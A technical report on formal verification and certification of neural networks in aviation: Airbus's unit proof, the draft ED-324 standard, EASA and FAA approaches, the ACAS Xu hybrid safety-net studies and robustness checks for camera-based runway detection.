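1. During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, which states what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.
2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. Caveat works backwards from the guarantee to find what must be true when the function starts, and tries to prove that the assumptions ensure this.

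For example, suppose a function computes y = x + 1 and must return at most 10. Caveat works backwards from this limit and calculates that x must be at most 9. If the contract requires x to be at most 5, the function is correct. When Caveat can't complete a proof automatically, an engineer can transform the formula step by step while Caveat checks each step.

Unit proof replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. DO-178B did not provide for this, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative method of compliance. Airbus also had to qualify Caveat. DO-333 now includes the A380 case as an example, according to Military Embedded Systems.

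The credit covered only one part of the process. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris write in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that only the design phase and unit validation changed. Airbus still tested the integrated software, analysed the compiler's output and searched for unreachable code by hand. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort than unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier.

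Astrée, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, uses abstract interpretation, as PyRAT does. It proves that a C program contains no runtime errors, such as division by zero or access outside an array. In 2003 it proved this for the A340's primary flight control software, and its developers then extended it to the A380's. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms. Its developers achieved this by specialising it for the kind of control program that Airbus generates from graphical models.

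Astrée seems to have received less certification credit than Caveat. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues still listed Astrée among the techniques being validated for future use. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot wrote that Airbus did not see proofs of the absence of runtime errors as an alternative to testing.

But Airbus had by then qualified two other tools based on abstract interpretation. aiT computes an upper bound on a program's running time, and Stackanalyzer computes one on its stack memory use. The authorities had therefore accepted evidence from abstract interpretation, the method PyRAT uses, long before PyRAT existed.

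Dassault Aviation experimented with using Frama-C to verify the flight control software of its Falcon jets, a task still closer to PyRAT's. The software relies on a few hundred assertions, typically that a value stays within a certain range, which engineers had previously justified by hand. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and deductive proof the rest.

According to *Formalise to automate*, by 2018 Airbus considered formal techniques ready for large-scale use and was revising all its design and verification processes to take advantage of them. Caveat had taken about three years to go from the first published trials to industrial use, and it was another nine years before the standard accommodated such use.

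### Why a trained network doesn't fit

The code that runs a neural network is short and fairly ordinary. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that existing methods can check that it computes a ReLU correctly and that its sums don't overflow. The difficulty is with the weights, which determine what the network does. Training produces them from data, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

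Structural coverage also loses its value. In an ordinary program, different inputs take different paths through the code, but almost every input to a neural network runs the same code, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

DO-333's alternative to structural coverage doesn't solve the problem. The table compares Airbus's unit proofs with what a verifier such as PyRAT can offer for a trained network.

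| DO-333 check | Unit proof at Airbus | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs cover every requirement | Caveat proves each contract | A verifier can prove the properties that engineers have written |
| Requirements cover all inputs and outputs | The contracts specify every output in every case | The properties cover some situations, and the data define the rest |
| No unintended dependence | Engineers compare the code's data flow with the design | Every input can usually influence every output |
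| No code without a requirement | Formal proof and manual review | The weights can't be matched to requirements |

A verifier helps mainly with the first check. The second causes the most trouble, because engineers use machine learning where they can't write a complete specification. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case, since its lookup tables specify a score for every grid point. Even there, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that formal methods have provided strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to show that a network agrees with the table across the whole grid.

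No such table exists for a camera system that looks for a runway. The requirement consists partly of labelled images, so a manufacturer has to show that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and a proof about the network cannot show this.

### The DEEL white paper

Delseny and colleagues wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* for DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme run by the Saint Exupéry institute and ANITI with two organisations in Montreal. The contributors came from aviation, rail and car companies, ONERA, and the French defence procurement agency (DGA). The reviewers included an EASA expert. Hervé Delseny of Airbus had also co-written the 2009 and 2013 papers on unit proof.

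The white paper covers only networks that finish learning before they enter service. It identifies seven challenges for certification: assessing the probability of errors, resilience, writing specifications, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability.

Delseny and colleagues make a good case for formal proof in their chapter on robustness. They report that researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer, but new attacks defeated each published defence within weeks. They conclude that neither adding a defence nor failing to find an adversarial example proves local robustness, and that the number of examples an attack finds is not an acceptable measure for a critical system.

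Designers can prove a property after training, using a tool such as PyRAT, or build it into the network. For example, they can construct a network whose output never decreases when a given input increases, or limit how fast the output can change. Built-in guarantees hold whatever the training data, but they restrict the design and are available only for certain properties.

Delseny and colleagues objected to proofs after training mainly because the tools worked only on small networks. This is less true now, although the tools still cannot handle many image problems. The other objection in their white paper, which still holds, is that the size of the change to each pixel is a poor measure of whether two images look alike, so a proof of robustness may not cover the changes that matter in flight.

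### ED-324/ARP6983

ED-324, also called ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales chair the European group, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*. Regulators and universities also take part.

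The committee first analysed why existing standards weren't enough and published its findings in April 2021. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of Draft 7 to the FAA, the standard's first edition will cover only supervised learning in which the network doesn't change after training, and only assurance level C and below. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which include the most critical software, where Airbus had used unit proof.

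The draft introduces the machine learning constituent. This consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need, and engineers assess it as a single unit. Its development has six main stages:

1. Define the constituent's requirements and architecture.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Design and train the model.
4. Check that the requirements are correct and complete.
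5. Check that the data and the trained model meet their requirements.
6. Implement the model in software or hardware and check that it still performs as it did after training.

Existing standards, such as DO-178C, still govern the software and hardware themselves. The committee calls the whole process W-shaped because it adds a V-shaped sequence of design and verification for the model before the usual V for its implementation.

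A verifier's results could count as evidence in at least two places. At stage 5, engineers could use PyRAT to prove that the trained model meets a safety property or is robust around given inputs. They could also verify the constituent, whose requirements can be in physical units because it includes the data processing. CAISAR's method of adding the unit conversions to the network would suit this second use well.

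At stage 6, engineers could try to prove that a quantised network's outputs stay close to those of the original. Such a proof would be particularly valuable because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, engineers can't establish the match by checking individual software or hardware items. But the proof must cover both networks, and every verifier in the CAISAR experiments timed out on a property of this kind.

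A verifier could also support stage 4 indirectly, because a counterexample may cast doubt on the requirement rather than the network, as with ACAS Xu property 2. Researchers have applied the draft process to ACAS Xu, which gives a more detailed example of what such evidence might look like.

The publication of ED-324 has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page gave a target of 31 December 2025. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE held a consultation on the draft from 1 August to mid-September. By then the committee was aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December and a meeting scheduled for 7 December. Another delay is quite possible. The accompanying reports with examples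 and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

### EASA's rules and the MLEAP study

EASA began publishing concept papers in 2021, without waiting for ED-324, to describe the evidence it expects from applicants. The second edition, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work with them (level 2). These levels describe the relationship between the machine and its user, and are separate from assurance levels A to E. A third edition, proposed in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (level 3), which includes operations without a human user present. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

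The concept papers are non-binding guidance. EASA first proposed binding rules in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. It also refers to the draft of ED-324. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

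While the standard is still a draft, EASA can set conditions for individual projects. Like the draft, EASA initially accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and it accepts none in components at assurance level A or B.

A verifier can help meet several of EASA's objectives. Applicants must show that a model is robust to small changes in its inputs, and that converting it from the training environment to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. They must also provide quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform in operation than on its test data. A verifier doesn't normally supply these bounds. Its proof holds for every input in X, however unlikely, but doesn't show how often the model will be right over its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

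EASA commissioned a two-year study, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. The European research programme Horizon Europe funded it, and Airbus Protect carried it out with LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis, a French company that analyses neural networks by abstract interpretation. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, lists three topics: whether data are representative, whether performance generalises, and whether models and learning algorithms are robust. The consortium tested methods on aviation examples and proposed a development process based on EASA's W shape.

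MLEAP examined verification tools, and its early findings went into the second concept paper. But MLEAP didn't establish formal verification as a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing after the final report, say EASA is still exploring the formal analysis of neural networks, along with runtime monitors and automatically generated test data.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe that company's Recommended Cruise Level function as an early example. The function uses a compact neural network to suggest altitudes to the pilot. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety.

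Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. Collins's initial submission described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its performance in tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention a formal proof. An applicant can therefore reach such an agreement without a proof, at least for a function with so little influence on safety.

Verifiers may nevertheless come to matter more to the FAA than they do under the European approach. The FAA has criticised ED-324 for focusing on the development process instead of the finished model, and it wants applicants to measure six characteristics of that model. One is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A robustness proof can guarantee an upper limit on that change, whereas tests can only find the largest change among the inputs tried.

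### Could a neural network verifier be qualified?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have qualified a neural network verifier for airborne use. The rules on how much a verifier's proofs would count toward certification aren't final, so manufacturers have had little reason to pay for qualification.

Qualifying a verifier may not be the hardest part, because a verifier for a level C network would need only tool qualification level 5 if ED-324 follows the DO-330 scheme. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concluded from earlier industrial use that a formal method for critical software should be automatic and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT meets both conditions on an ordinary processor, but not on a GPU.

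To qualify PyRAT, a manufacturer would want to test it on problems with known answers that cover the kinds of layer and property in its own project. The right answers to most VNN-COMP problems are unknown, but the competition's networks with hidden counterexamples could serve as a model.

The manufacturer would also have to show that the proof applies to the program on the aircraft. DO-178C already requires this when engineers prove a property of source code, and Airbus met the requirement by analysing the compiler's output. PyRAT analyses an ONNX file, which someone must convert into code and compile, so the manufacturer would have to show that the proof still holds despite any changes in rounding this introduces. If engineers used CAISAR to prepare the problem, they would also have to qualify CAISAR or check the network it produces by other means.

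A proof from PyRAT is hard for others to check, unlike a counterexample. Running a second, independently written verifier through CAISAR would give some protection against bugs in either one, although it isn't clear that a certification authority would accept agreement between the two tools in place of qualification.

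## The collision avoidance study with Airbus

The ACAS Xu lookup tables prescribe an advisory for every situation on their grid, so engineers can check a neural network against the complete tables rather than only against selected properties. Airbus and several French partners have therefore tried to prove that neural networks agree with the tables, keeping part of the tables on board for situations where the proof fails. They proposed this design in 2021 and built a certification argument for it in 2022. In 2024 they studied a version with 8-bit integer networks, which they verified with PyRAT.

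### A network with a fallback

The ACAS-Xu lookup tables take up more than 4 gigabytes, which is too large for current avionics. The 45 standard neural networks are small enough, but they sometimes choose a different advisory from the tables. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues aimed to compress the tables without making the system less safe.

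Katz and colleagues had checked ten properties of those networks. Damour and colleagues thought this was not enough for certification, partly because the properties have no explicit link to the standard for collision avoidance. The tables are part of that standard, so the group used the tables themselves as the requirement.

The study's controller has three parts. Neural networks make most of the decisions. A safety net stores the table entries for situations in which the networks' output might differ from the tables. A check module selects which of the two to use in each new situation. The safety net and the check module contain no machine learning, so existing standards such as DO-178C apply to them.

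The group trained its networks on the complete tables and measured their accuracy on the same data, which contain every case the tables prescribe. The aim is for the networks to memorise these cases, so the group did not need separate test data. Researchers normally use such data because a network that has memorised its examples may do badly on new ones.

The networks still made mistakes, partly because small networks reproduce abrupt changes in score poorly. When the intruder is less than 5,000 feet away, an advisory's score can jump from 0 to 15,000. Average accuracy also doesn't show the problem well, because most of the table is easy. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of its entries are "clear of conflict". Below 5,000 feet, that share falls to 15%, while 38% are strong left turns and 36% are strong right turns.

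### Checking one box

The group divided the input space into boxes whose borders are neighbouring values on the tables' grid. For a box B, the requirement is

advisories that the network can give anywhere in B ⊆ advisories that the table gives at the corners of B.

With all five inputs, there are 36.784 million boxes. Damour and colleagues began with a smaller problem. They set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero and fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which they considered the worst case in most situations. Only the distance and the two angles still varied, which gave 304,000 boxes. Each speed has 12 grid values and therefore 11 intervals, so letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121.

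This example uses the study's speeds, but the borders and scores are invented. An intruder is 4,000 to 5,000 feet away and 0 to 9 degrees off the drone's nose. Its heading differs from the drone's by 171 to 180 degrees, so it is flying almost straight at the drone. The two aircraft approach each other at about 852 feet per second and would meet in less than six seconds.

The box has eight corners. Suppose the table prescribes a strong left turn at three of them and a strong right turn at the other five. The network may then choose either strong turn anywhere in the box, but never a weak turn or "clear of conflict". Since the lowest score wins, the verifier has to show that each forbidden advisory always scores higher than at least one of the permitted ones. Suppose it computes these bounds:

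| Difference between scores | Range over the box |
|---|---|
| strong right − clear of conflict | −2,100 to −300 |
| strong right − weak right | −800 to −50 |
| strong right − weak left | −700 to 15 |
| strong left − weak left | −650 to −20 |

A strong right turn always scores lower than both "clear of conflict" and a weak right turn, which rules out those two advisories. It may not always score lower than a weak left turn, but a strong left turn does, which rules out the weak left turn too. This completes the proof that the network never chooses a forbidden advisory in this box.

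If the last range had extended above zero, the box would have stayed undecided. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, which over-approximates, on all 304,000 boxes in about 15 minutes. They then gave the undecided boxes to the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet, which took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network. DeepPoly succeeded where the scores were far apart, and the exact solvers were needed mainly where the drone has to turn.

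When the proof fails, the engineers add the box to the safety net. The box's borders are six four-byte numbers, which take up 24 bytes. If the drone later meets a situation inside that box, the check module takes the advisory from the stored extract instead of the network.

### How many boxes the proofs cover

ANITI worked on the problem with the DEEL programme's certification group and Collins Aerospace, and published results in 2023 for four sets of networks. One is the standard set that Katz and colleagues verified. The labels of the other three seem to refer to how the group trained them.

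| Networks | Boxes proved, 3 inputs | Time | Boxes proved, 5 inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 254,670 (84%) | 5 days | none given | more than a year |
| "Adversarial" | 286,023 (94%) | 17 hours | 34,352,549 (93.4%) | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 272,212 (90%) | 32 hours | none given | more than a month |
| "deellip" | 280,000 (92%) | 26 minutes | 34,173,698 (92.9%) | 3 days |

The "deellip" networks probably come from DEEL's software library for networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. The group proved almost as many boxes for them as for the "adversarial" networks, in a small fraction of the time. For this problem, how engineers train a network can evidently determine whether a proof takes days or is impractical.

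Boniol and colleagues found that the standard networks often differ from the table where it prescribes a turn. The networks can still agree with it on 84% of the boxes because most of the input space requires no turn. The percentages therefore measure how often the drone could use the network, not how well the network would perform in an emergency.

### The size of the safety net

The networks take up little memory. One with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has 13,305 weights and biases, which occupy 53 kilobytes at four bytes each. Whether the hybrid controller is small enough for a drone therefore depends mostly on the size of the safety net.

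Published sizes for the three-input problem vary widely. Damour and colleagues give 974 kilobytes for the standard networks and about 4 kilobytes for each of their own two designs. At 24 bytes per box, these sizes correspond to roughly 40,600 and 170 boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), cites the same study but gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the two designs. ANITI's later counts imply at least 17,977 unproved boxes, or 431 kilobytes. All of these sizes would be acceptable on an aircraft.

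The five-input problem is harder, and even the best result leaves about 2.43 million boxes unproved. The borders of a five-dimensional box take 40 bytes, so storing them all in the same way would require 97 megabytes, not counting the table entries. Boniol and colleagues cite a similar figure from earlier work, about 65 megabytes with one of the table's parameters fixed. The fallback would then be more than a hundred times larger than the networks.

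A better format could reduce this, because the boxes come from a fixed grid and the software doesn't need to store their borders individually. One bit per box would be enough to mark where the network is unsafe, and 36.784 million bits take up 4.6 megabytes. The controller would still need the table's advisories for the unsafe boxes, and engineers would have to certify both the stored data and the code that reads them.

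### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim about a system. It divides the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as a proof or a test report. It can also include "defeaters", circumstances in which the conclusion might not hold. The 2021 paper outlined a case with 120 elements, based on ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems.

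A year later, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022) organised the argument around the draft of ED-324. It used patterns that other projects could reuse and applied them to ACAS Xu. Although some authors belonged to the committee writing the standard, the team presented the paper as its own interpretation and warned that parts might have to change.

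The main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The authorities recognise the tables, so a controller that always makes a decision the tables allow meets its functional requirements.
2. The boxes together cover the whole range of inputs, so checking every box checks the network against the complete requirement.
3. The verifier proves agreement on most boxes, and the engineers know before the flight which boxes remain.
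4. In the remaining boxes, the check module uses the tables.
5. The controller therefore makes an allowed decision for every input.

A trained network normally lacks a complete requirement, but the tables provide one. A proof that the network meets it can replace the missing link between individual weights and requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes this as exhaustive verification against the requirements, with every remaining disagreement recorded and corrected.

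The applicant has to show both agreement with the standardised tables and a development process disciplined enough to make errors unlikely. Damour and colleagues included a defeater that agreement with the tables might not convince an authority, given how opaque the networks are. They answered it with simulator tests that compared how the hybrid controller and the original tables behave in the same encounters.

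The verifier matters more in this argument than in an ordinary test campaign. If a bug leads to a false proof, the engineers leave a dangerous box out of the safety net, and the drone follows the network in that box. Under DO-330, a verifier normally needs only the least strict level of tool qualification. An authority could reasonably ask for a stricter level here, because this verifier helps determine the contents of the airborne software.

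### Integer networks and PyRAT

The certification argument covers the network the verifier analyses, but the drone runs a program compiled for its own computer, and ED-324 requires engineers to check that program too. Valot, Fabre and colleagues write in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, that both EASA and the ED-324 committee set only high-level objectives for this step. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) proposes a precise notation for the model, so that programmers can distribute its calculations over a processor without changing what it computes.

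ANITI's code generator, ACETONE, turns a trained network into C code. The team measures success by the largest difference between the C program's outputs and the training software's, and obtained differences of about one millionth. Even a difference this small can change the decision when two advisories have almost the same score.

In 2024, Gabreau, Teulières and colleagues from Airbus, CEA, the Saint Exupéry institute and Inria presented *A study of an ACAS-Xu exact implementation using ED-324/ARP6983*. "Exact implementation" probably means that the onboard program computes the same results as the model that engineers trained and verified. The network may still not reproduce the tables exactly, so the controller needs a fallback.

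The study used networks quantised to 8-bit integers. Integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow, which is easy to rule out for ACAS Xu. An 8-bit number and the offset subtracted from it can differ by at most 255, so a product of two such differences is at most 65,025. A neuron with 50 inputs adds 50 of these products, so its sum is at most about 3.3 million, far below the 2 billion that a 32-bit integer can hold. Two computers can therefore organise the multiplications differently and still get the same sums, so rounding can affect only the remaining floating-point operations, which PyRAT's bounds cover.

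Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT followed the method of the 2021 paper to verify the network's operational design domain (ODD). The ODD for a camera would include the weather and the time of day, while engineers can define the one for ACAS Xu by its input ranges. PyRAT checks where the quantised network makes only decisions that the table allows, and splits any box of inputs that it can't settle in one analysis. Airbus then built a hybrid system that uses the network only where PyRAT has verified it.

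Comparing the network directly with the table also means Airbus doesn't have to prove that the quantised network's outputs stay close to the original's. The verifiers in the CAISAR experiments timed out on that kind of property. If the quantised network makes an allowed decision throughout a box, it doesn't matter how far its scores differ from the original's.

CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* lists the work among PyRAT's applications. But Lemesle and colleagues don't report how many boxes PyRAT proved, how long it took or how large the resulting fallback was. The study therefore shows that PyRAT can analyse the integer networks, but not how often they would be used instead of the fallback. ANITI's figures of 84% to 94% are the best available guide, though they come from other networks and other verifiers.

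### What agreement means near a change of advisory

Damour and colleagues say their system's outputs are exactly the same as the tables'. This is true in the 87% of boxes where the table gives the same advisory at every corner. In the other 13%, the requirement allows the network to give the advisory of any corner, whereas the original system rounds to the nearest grid point.

In the earlier example, the drone could be right next to a corner where the table prescribes a strong right turn. The network could output a strong left turn there, or even at the corner itself, and still satisfy the property, because another corner allows it. This will often be harmless, since two advisories usually have similar scores where the table switches between them. But similar scores don't make it safe to alternate between advisories, and a drone that turned left one second and right the next could end up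 flying straight ahead.

A box proof covers one decision, but safety depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move. In *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2021) from Collins Aerospace, ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA treat the networks and the aircraft as one control loop. The 2021 hybrid paper also describes plans to add this kind of analysis, which is demanding for quantised networks. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, notes that researchers who verify quantised networks typically study only inputs and outputs, although rounding errors can accumulate over repeated decisions.

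When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one, but the box property guarantees only that one of the allowed advisories has the lowest score. The other scores could be badly wrong even when the property is proved, so the combined decision could differ from the one the tables would give.

### The tables as the reference

A hybrid controller that agrees with the tables also has their faults. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks. Five properties held in all five tables, and property 8 held in the only table to which it applies. The other four each failed in at least two tables.

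Properties 1 and 2 are hard to interpret because they concern scores, and Boniol and colleagues stored only the decisions. The failures of properties 5 and 7 are clearer. Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, failed where the previous advisory was already a right turn. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, failed where the previous advisory was a weak turn.

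These failures don't prove that the tables are dangerous. Katz and colleagues checked both properties only on networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies both. A drone that is already turning may need different advice. Boniol and colleagues conclude that engineers have to decide whether correct behaviour is defined by the tables or by the properties that describe what people expect of them. The hybrid design depends on engineers choosing the tables.

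*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) criticises the design of the tables themselves, including their size, the forcing of continuous measurements onto an artificial grid, and the assumption of a single intruder. It suggests using deep reinforcement learning to improve the policy. The resulting network might avoid collisions better than the tables, but the more it improved on them, the less the argument from agreement with the tables would apply.

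### Alternatives to formal verification

The table's rounding rule may allow a simpler way to build the hybrid controller. If the software also rounded each situation to the nearest grid point before running the network, the network could receive only a finite number of inputs. Engineers could then test every input without a verifier and store the correct advisory wherever the network's was wrong.

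The five tables contain about 449 million grid points. In Boniol and colleagues' tests, a standard network averaged 1.6 microseconds per decision on a desktop computer, so checking every grid point would take about 12 minutes. On the slowest embedded board they tried, it would take less than three days. Running the check on the drone's own computer would also test the installed program, including its actual rounding behaviour.

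*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* takes this approach with simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The DLR team trained 120 combinations of network size, activation function and output format, five times each, and compared every network with the table at every grid point. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance, reproducing at least 97% of the entries. With the fallback added, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its table, and the vertical system was more than ten times smaller.

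The DLR team also found that networks trained to choose an advisory generally did better than networks trained to reproduce all the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite on the ACAS Xu tables. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it isn't clear which result would apply to the full problem.

Checking every grid point guarantees the right advisory at those points, including those near a change of advisory, but unlike proving every box, it guarantees nothing between them. A verifier is therefore useful if the network receives the measurements without rounding. Avoiding rounding could be an advantage, because neighbouring angles on the grid are about 9 degrees apart and rounding can shift an angle by about 4.5 degrees. But the tables don't specify what the network should do between grid points, so the proof can't show that the network's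 decisions there are better than the table's.

Boniol and colleagues go further and replace the network with binary decision diagrams, which store its decisions. Each diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and merges branches that lead to the same results. The work is part of a thesis at ISAE-SUPAERO on compressing and verifying ACAS Xu. Boniol describes the thesis as still in progress in *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*.

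To build a diagram, they number the grid values of each of the six inputs and write the numbers in binary, using 30 bits in total. They choose a code in which neighbouring values differ by only one bit, because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, reordering them reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

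The compiled diagrams are both small and fast. On four embedded boards, they took an average of 3 to 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. On a programmable chip, no decision took longer than 2.2 microseconds.

To check a property, Boniol and colleagues build a second diagram of the situations in which the property would fail, and test whether the two diagrams overlap. This also works for conditions that a box can't express, such as "the intruder is slower than the drone". They proved that all five tables advise "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder approaches from almost directly behind and is between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away.

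For one intruder, the diagrams seem better. They reproduce the tables' decisions exactly, need no fallback and use less memory than the reported hybrid with five inputs. An applicant would still have to certify about 1.5 million lines of generated C code, although the team has checked the program against every table entry. Neither design offers reliable scores for encounters with several intruders, because the diagrams contain no scores and the proofs don't guarantee the networks' scores.

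The hybrid design may be more useful for larger tables. The DLR team estimates that the full ACAS X specifications cover state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than those of the team's simplified systems. Running a network on every grid point would take much longer, and nobody has shown that decision diagrams would stay small. Box proofs would also become less practical, because each additional input multiplies the number of boxes. They are feasible for ACAS Xu because it has few inputs, all of them physical quantities with a limited number of grid values.

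### From study to aircraft

Nobody appears to have flown the hybrid controller or obtained certification for it. ANITI lists ACAS Xu as an academic use case, and the two papers from 2021 and 2022 set out arguments that engineers could put to a certification authority but that no authority had accepted.

Speed should not be an obstacle, because ACAS Xu needs only one decision per second. ANITI tested ACETONE's C code for one of the compact network designs from the 2021 paper. The code took about 534,000 processor cycles per decision when measured, and an analysis tool calculated a maximum of 6.1 million cycles for a simpler processor. Even at 60 million cycles per second, that maximum is about a tenth of a second.

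Certification is a bigger obstacle. A wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards an intruder, so an authority might well require a higher assurance level than C, the highest that the first edition of ED-324 will cover. The safety net wouldn't necessarily solve this, because in the boxes that the verifier has proved, nothing else checks the network's decision in flight.

In 2026, ONERA advertised a thesis on quantisation methods compatible with formal verification and certification, with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. The other two use cameras to land on a runway and to find an emergency landing site.

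## Verifying networks that read camera images: ONERA, Airbus and the Toulouse institutes

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that reads a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608, far too many for the box-by-box checks used in the collision avoidance studies. Engineers also can't write down the set of all images that show a runway, so they can't state the requirement directly.

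The camera's position is easier to describe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines landing conditions by six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. But the pixels also depend on the airport, the light, the weather and the camera. To use these ranges, a verifier would need a reliable mathematical model of how a scene becomes an image.

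Researchers therefore fall back on local robustness and prove that a stated disturbance of one image doesn't spoil the network's answer. Three disturbances are common:

- noise, where every pixel value can change independently by up to ε
- brightness, where the same amount b is added to every pixel value
- contrast, where one factor c stretches or shrinks every pixel's difference from a fixed grey level

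A single number can describe a change in brightness or contrast, while noise can change every input independently. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, use this fact by adding a layer in front of the network. For a pure brightness change, the layer's only variable input is the brightness shift b, so the verifier Marabou has to search one interval instead of a 1,024-dimensional space.

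The network in that study takes grey images of 32 by 32 pixels and classifies whether a taxiing aircraft is facing another aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 85.3% of the test images correctly. The team tested many combinations of noise and brightness around each of these images. They avoided 59% of the calls to Marabou because a counterexample for one disturbance also applies to every larger one, and a proof also covers every smaller one. The analysis still timed out on 48 of the 1,145 images, with a limit of 80 hours per image.

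The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce a camera's noise but can't control the light outdoors. But part of the result was inevitable, because noise of up to ε includes every brightness change of up to ε. A network can therefore never be more robust to noise than to brightness changes of the same size.

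### The CertifAI chair

Claire Pagetti of ONERA leads CertifAI, ANITI's chair on certification, whose members include Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus. Its test cases are landing an aircraft by camera, finding an emergency landing site for a drone in a city, detecting intruding drones, and ACAS Xu.

In *towards AI-based applications certification*, Pagetti (2023) lists work on the ED-324 standard among the chair's main accomplishments. ANITI specifies that members contributed mostly to the section on implementation. The chair also worked on ACAS Xu and the code generator ACETONE, and studied with the chip company NXP how hardware faults affect a network's answers.

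CertifEmbAI has succeeded CertifAI, with Pagetti, Ducoffe and Gauffriau as principal investigators. According to ANITI's *Objectives of the chair*, the team has verified networks with few inputs and is moving on to computer vision, particularly object detection. Noémie Cohen is writing a thesis on this from 2023 to 2026, supervised by two researchers from Airbus and two from ONERA. It is a CIFRE thesis, a French arrangement in which a company employs the doctoral student. This collaboration produced the chair's main result on images, a method for verifying object detectors.

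### Landing by camera

The landing system estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway in three stages:

1. A detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box.
2. Another network finds the runway's features, such as its four corners, in the cropped image.
3. A geometric calculation converts the positions of these features into the position of the aircraft.

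Few open datasets of runway images existed, so engineers from Airbus, ONERA, the Saint Exupéry institute and the company Scalian made one. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of mostly synthetic images and the program that generates them. The program can use geometry to label the runway's corners automatically, while people labelled the real landing footage by hand. ANITI counted 33 runways in the training images. The synthetic test images showed 79 runways, and the real test footage showed 38.

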